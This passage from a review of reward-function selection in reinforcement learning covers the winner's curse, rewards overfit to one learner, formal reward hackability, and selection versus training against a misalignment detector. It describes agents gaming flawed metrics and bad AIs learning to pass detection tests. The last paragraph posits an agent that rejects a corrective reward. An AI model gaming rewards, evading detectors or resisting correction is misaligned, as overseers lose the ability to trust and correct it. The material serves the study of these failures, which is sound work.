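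Shrinkage lowers the winner's estimate without changing the ranking if all the errors are the same size, but it can change the ranking if they differ. For example, a second candidate with a prediction of 72% and an error of 3 points gets a fraction of $25/34$, or 0.74, and an estimate of 69%. This puts it ahead of the candidate predicted to reach 80%. The lower bounds that ShareChat used also favour precise predictions, but they are deliberately pessimistic, whereas shrinkage estimates the score the designer should expect.

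The designer has to estimate $\tau$. The variance of the predictions is $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, so if the predictions have a variance of 125 and the error variance is 100, the real differences between the rewards have a variance of 25. With only 16 candidates, the estimate of 125 has a standard error of about 46, which is larger than the 25. Results from earlier searches on similar tasks would help. Shrinkage also can't correct an error that all the predictions share, such as a simulator's overestimate of every robot's performance.

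Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a refined version of the method on experiments at Meta. They report less bias and more reliable intervals than with existing methods, even when the data substantially violated their assumptions.

To check for this problem, a designer can retrain the agent on the winning reward with new random seeds and compare the results with the prediction. The new runs were not used in the selection, so they give an unbiased score. Selection may partly explain why Pinterest's forecasts for its least active users were too high for all three policies, because the researchers chose those policies using the same kind of estimate.

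### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied what happens when a designer tunes a reward with one learning algorithm and then uses another. Let $F(r,D)$ be the average score on the evaluation metric of agents trained on reward $r$ in the settings $D$, where a setting is an algorithm with its hyperparameters and an environment. The reward $r_1$ is overfit to the settings $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ satisfies

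$$F(r_1,D_1) > F(r_2,D_1) \quad\text{but}\quad F(r_1,D) < F(r_2,D)$$

where $D$ is the wider range of settings in which the designer wants the reward to work. If the designer will only ever use $D_1$, then $r_1$ is the right choice. Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward for a particular agent in just this way.

Booth and colleagues used a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world with episodes of 200 steps. As before, the metric counts the steps without hunger. They removed the rewards that obviously favoured endless drinking, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward in each setting and ranked the rewards by total score over all of training.

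Some comparisons changed only the discount factor $\gamma$. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$, 11% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.5. Other comparisons changed the learning rate or the algorithm. The algorithm tests used 107 rewards and included three deep-learning methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
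| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Other three pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two rewards rank in the same order in both settings about 53.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. One reward had a total score of roughly 12,600 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 94,300 at 0.8, averaged over 1,000 runs. Booth and colleagues also compared the best reward for one setting with the top three from another, and the best reward for that setting did significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

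Chance must account for some of the disagreement, because each ranking comes from only ten runs per reward. The total score also counts early mistakes, so the rankings partly measure how fast agents learn. A designer who cares only about the final policy might find more agreement. All the experiments use one small task, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the correlations are too low to assume, without checking, that a ranking will hold for a different algorithm.

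Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning then had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They trained agents as they went and tried 4.1 rewards on average. For 53% of them, the final reward failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing there. The task was encoded correctly by 83% of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but by only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

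The most common cause was that participants scored each situation by how good it seemed and forgot that the agent adds up rewards over time. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave it a reward of 0.3 per step. The best policy under that reward is to stand by the water and drink forever.

Booth and colleagues also retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had dropped a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

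The test behind the 68% figure was lenient. "Clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, and each earlier reward had three chances to achieve it. The finding about invalid rewards is stronger evidence of a practical problem because it doesn't depend on which learner the participant used.

### When the metric leaves something out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise condition for when improving one score can make another worse. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

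$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions. Here we can take $J_1$ as the designer's metric and $J_2$ as what the designer really wants. They are unhackable if no pair of policies gets opposite rankings.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A metric that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a robot that scores higher on it has cleaned at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. But if the kitchen is worth 1.5, a robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0, although the owner prefers the clean kitchen. In this house, the metric can safely leave out a room only if that room is worth no more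 than each of the rooms it counts.

Most metrics fail this test when the agent can follow any policy. Suppose the metric and the true goal agree on the best and worst policies, and the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of the two to follow. On either measure, every other policy is then worth the same as some mixture of these two. Say policy C is worth as much as a 40% chance of the best policy according to the metric, but as much as a 70% chance according to the true goal. A mixture with a 55% chance of the best policy is then better than C on the metric but worse on the true goal. Such disagreements are impossible only if the metric and the true goal rank all policies identically.

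Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies that choose each action from the current state alone, and that it holds even if the agent considers only policies close to the best. The two exceptions are a metric that ranks all policies correctly and one that gives them all the same score.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes a metric hackable, even if training would never find either policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a metric that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates that work's definition, such a metric is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse by the true reward than the base policy. This is closer to the practical question of whether the new agent would be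 worse than the designer's current one.

For a choice among trained agents, what matters is how the omitted quantity varies from one candidate to the next. Let each agent's true value be $M+U$, where the metric records $M$ and misses $U$. If both are normally distributed with standard deviations $s_M$ and $s_U$ and correlation $\rho$, picking the highest $M$ out of $n$ candidates changes the expected true value by

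$$m_n\,(s_M + \rho\,s_U)$$

compared with picking at random. The factor $m_n$ is the same one as in the optimizer's curse, about 1.8 for 16 candidates.

In the delivery firm's case, $U$ could be the effect on pedestrians. With $s_M = 1$, $s_U = 2$ and $\rho = -0.3$, choosing the best of 16 candidates raises the true value by 0.7. With $\rho = -0.6$, it lowers the true value by 0.35, and choosing the best of 96 lowers it by 0.5. So if a high score usually comes with harm to something important, a wider search makes the result worse, and more accurate predictions of $M$ would not help.

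The rent that Wang and colleagues measured in language models is an example of such a gap, because it is reward that the answers don't deserve according to stronger judges.

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, examined high scores in robot training, where they wanted to find good recordings for a policy to imitate. For each starting position, they had one existing recording and four alternatives. A video model generated a video of each set of actions, and a reward model scored it. They had also run all the actions in a simulator, so they could check the scores.

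An alternative had the highest predicted score in 310 of 384 test cases, but in 219 of those it was actually worse than the existing recording. Taking the top-scoring recording every time still raised average quality slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, so the gains in the other 91 cases must have outweighed the losses in the 219. Most of the wrong choices came from prediction error, since the reward model did much better when it scored videos of what had really happened.

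In a second test, on a real robot, the top-scoring recordings completed the task in 45 of 60 cases, but ten of those involved a collision, an unstable final position or some similar fault. A designer who measured only completion would have counted those ten as successes.

### Choosing by a metric versus training on it

Designers who select rewards by a metric can reply that the alternative is choosing by intuition, and the study by Booth and colleagues shows how poorly that can work for practitioners. The designers can also argue that using a metric to choose among a few finished agents is much safer than training an agent to maximise it.

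*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this second argument with an example. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce a good AI, meaning one with the intended aims. A test passes 90% of the good AIs and 10% of the bad ones, but a very small change would let a bad AI pass. If the developer trains on the test, the bad AIs will probably learn to pass it, and an AI that passes still has a 10% chance of being good. If the developer instead trains with randomly chosen ideas and discards every AI that fails, good and bad AIs pass in the ratio $0.1\times 0.9$ to $0.9\times 0.1$, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being good.

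The theory of hackability gives this argument some support. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an imperfect metric that never reverses the true ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition the theorem lacked, to exclude some special cases where the policies differ in only one respect. A metric used to choose among 16 finished agents only has to rank those 16, whereas a reward used in training has to work for everything the agent might try. However, the theorem only establishes that such a metric exists, so the designer's metric may still reverse some pairs.

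The same paper shows that the guarantee fails when the simulator, rather than the metric, is imperfect. For some finite sets of policies, every simulator that ranks them differently from the real environment either gives them all the same score or reverses the order of at least one pair.

A simple calculation shows how much pressure selection exerts. Suppose a certain share of the candidate rewards lead to agents that game the metric, and that these agents always score highest. If the candidates are independent, the chance of choosing a gaming agent is the chance that there is at least one in the group:

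| Share of candidates that lead to gaming | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 62% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99.9% |

Choosing from $n$ candidates can make a rare fault at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single candidate. Training has no such limit, and can turn a rare trick into the agent's usual behaviour. The reply is therefore right for a short list of rewards that rarely lead to gaming, but it fails if the list is long or gaming is common among the candidates.

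It also weakens if the results influence which rewards come next. In Eureka, GPT-4 receives the scores from one round before it writes the next round's rewards, so later rewards can move towards whatever the metric overrates. The Alignment Forum post acknowledges that real validation often works like this and that developers usually look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first candidate that passes. A candidate reward may even contain the metric, or something close to it, in which case training on that reward is much the same as training on the metric.

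Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately optimize the metric as far as they can. Their method fits a reward network to the metric, trains several copies of the policy with that reward, keeps the copy with the highest metric score, and repeats. It beat the winner of an autonomous driving competition. This approach is sensible when the metric includes everything that matters, but it lets the agent exploit whatever the metric leaves out.

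A second post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that neither approach is always better. Once an AI passes a test, the odds that it is good are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of good AIs' chance of passing to bad AIs' chance. Training on the test usually lowers this ratio but may raise the prior odds. In the example above, if training on the test raised the share of good AIs from 10% to 60%, it would beat selection even if every bad AI then passed.

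According to the post, the candidates may also not be independent. If the same people or the same language model produced them all, one misunderstanding could make them all fail, so each failure should make the developer less confident in the rest. This is a serious objection for reward design, where one language model often writes every candidate.

### Keeping a second metric in reserve

A designer can choose a reward by one metric, then check it on another not used in the choice. If the second test in the Alignment Forum example is as good as the first and makes independent mistakes, an AI that passes both has a 90% chance of being good, up from 50%. If both tests make the same mistakes, passing the second doesn't raise the chance.

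The second metric should therefore measure what the first is likely to miss. For a robot that has to complete tasks, collisions are a good second metric. ShareChat chose its ranking weights by a learnt reward and then checked retention, which clearly rose on only one of its two platforms.

A reserve metric becomes less useful with repeated use. If a bad agent has a 10% chance of passing the check and the designer works down the ranking until one passes, a run of seven bad agents has a 52% chance of including one that passes. It is better to check one or two finalists and, if they fail, find out why before checking more.

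### Fresh environments and learners

Testing the winning reward in new environments can reveal that it encodes the wrong task. In the study by Booth and colleagues, moving the food and water to opposite corners exposed flaws in many rewards that had looked fine. A designer who can simulate the environment should include in these tests the hardest layouts that the agent is likely to meet.

Changing the learning algorithm takes more computation, because each new algorithm needs its own training runs. Checking three finalists with two more algorithms takes six runs, while checking all 16 candidates takes 32. Checking only the finalists can show that a reward's success depends on one algorithm, but it may not find a better reward. If rankings under different algorithms are almost uncorrelated, the top three under one algorithm are hardly more likely than any other three to include the best reward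 for another. A designer who needs a reward that works with several algorithms should compare all the candidates on short runs with each algorithm.

Teams that keep the same learner can skip this step, but they should compare the rewards again if they later change its settings. Booth and colleagues suggest that automated systems may do better by searching for the reward and the learner's settings together than by fixing the reward first.

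### Declining to act on a forecast

Kong and colleagues also trained an auditor to predict when the reward model is badly wrong. It learned from cases where the predicted score was at least 0.58, the real score was at most 0.42, and the two differed by at least 0.20. Their system replaces the existing recording only if the best alternative leads by more than 0.15 and the auditor rates the risk at 0.50 or less. PoEM's coverage score has a similar purpose.

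| Rule | Recordings replaced | Replacements that were worse | Average quality | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing recording | 0 | – | 0.444 | 73.25% |
| Take the highest score | 310 | 71% | 0.460 | 74.23% |
| Also require a lead of 0.15 | 186 | 65% | 0.459 | 74.78% |
| Also require a low audit risk | 111 | 53% | 0.460 | 76.25% |

The success rates are averages over 40 simulated tasks and three training seeds, for policies trained on a separate set of recordings chosen by the same rules. The full system raised success by 3 points, and about half of that came from the audit. On the real robot, it raised the share of selected recordings that completed the task cleanly from 58% to 70% (35 to 42 out of 60). That test used videos of real attempts, so it doesn't show that the auditor can recognise misleading imagined ones.

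Even with the audit, more than half of the replacements were worse than the original, and success fell by 1 point on one of the four groups of tasks. The auditor also needed a lot of evidence. The researchers trained and tested their models on 32,000 pairs of real and imagined outcomes, though each real outcome took at most eight robot commands. Auditing forecasts of whole training runs in the same way would require a finished run for every example. A more realistic rule for choosing rewards is to require a minimum lead, so that the designer keeps the current reward unless a candidate's shrunken estimate is clearly higher than the current agent's score.

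### Agents that judge an update before making it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, let the agent itself forecast what a new experience would teach it. Their agent learns a reward model and an estimate of future returns, and uses them as its present values. When it receives a reward that differs from what it expected, it proceeds as follows:

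1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates. One uses only the stored experience, and the other also uses the new step.
2. It tries out both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. It scores both with its present values, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It stores the new step if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the step and restarts the episode.

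The score for an attempt of $n$ steps is

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n\,\hat Q(s_n,a_n)$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned reward model and $\hat Q$ the estimated return from the last step onwards.

In one test, an agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points of reward whenever the agent steps on it. An ordinary learner keeps returning to that cell and moves the box down. The new agent predicts that learning from this bonus would lead it to push the box down, which is worse by its current values, so it discards the experience. In a variant where collecting the bonus doesn't interfere with the box, it accepts all the new experience, so it doesn't reject everything unexpected.

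Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. The ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards. The new agents never saw the true reward but ended up performing about as well as agents trained on it.

The researchers also prove a limit on the loss from a single decision. Suppose the agent's score for each policy is within $\epsilon$ of its true value. If the agent accepts an experience, the policy that includes it scores at least as high as the one that doesn't, so its true value can be lower by at most $2\epsilon$. By the same reasoning, the agent never rejects an experience that would improve its true performance by more than $2\epsilon$. Small losses could still add up over many decisions.

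The agent first needs experience without any reward hacking, or it can't distinguish the intended task from the hack. For the robot tasks, records of random behaviour were enough, because random actions rarely set off the faulty reward. The grid worlds needed a safe version with the fault removed, so the designer already had to know what the fault was. Most of the tests also used the true environment to try out the forecast policies, and every check requires two extra rounds of training.

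A designer could apply the same rule to whole reward functions by forecasting the result of training on a new reward, and rejecting the reward if the agent's present values rate that result as worse. This would protect a good reward from a bad replacement, but would also protect a bad reward. The delivery robot that values only parcels would reject the reward that penalises breakages, because it would forecast a drop from ten parcels an hour to seven.
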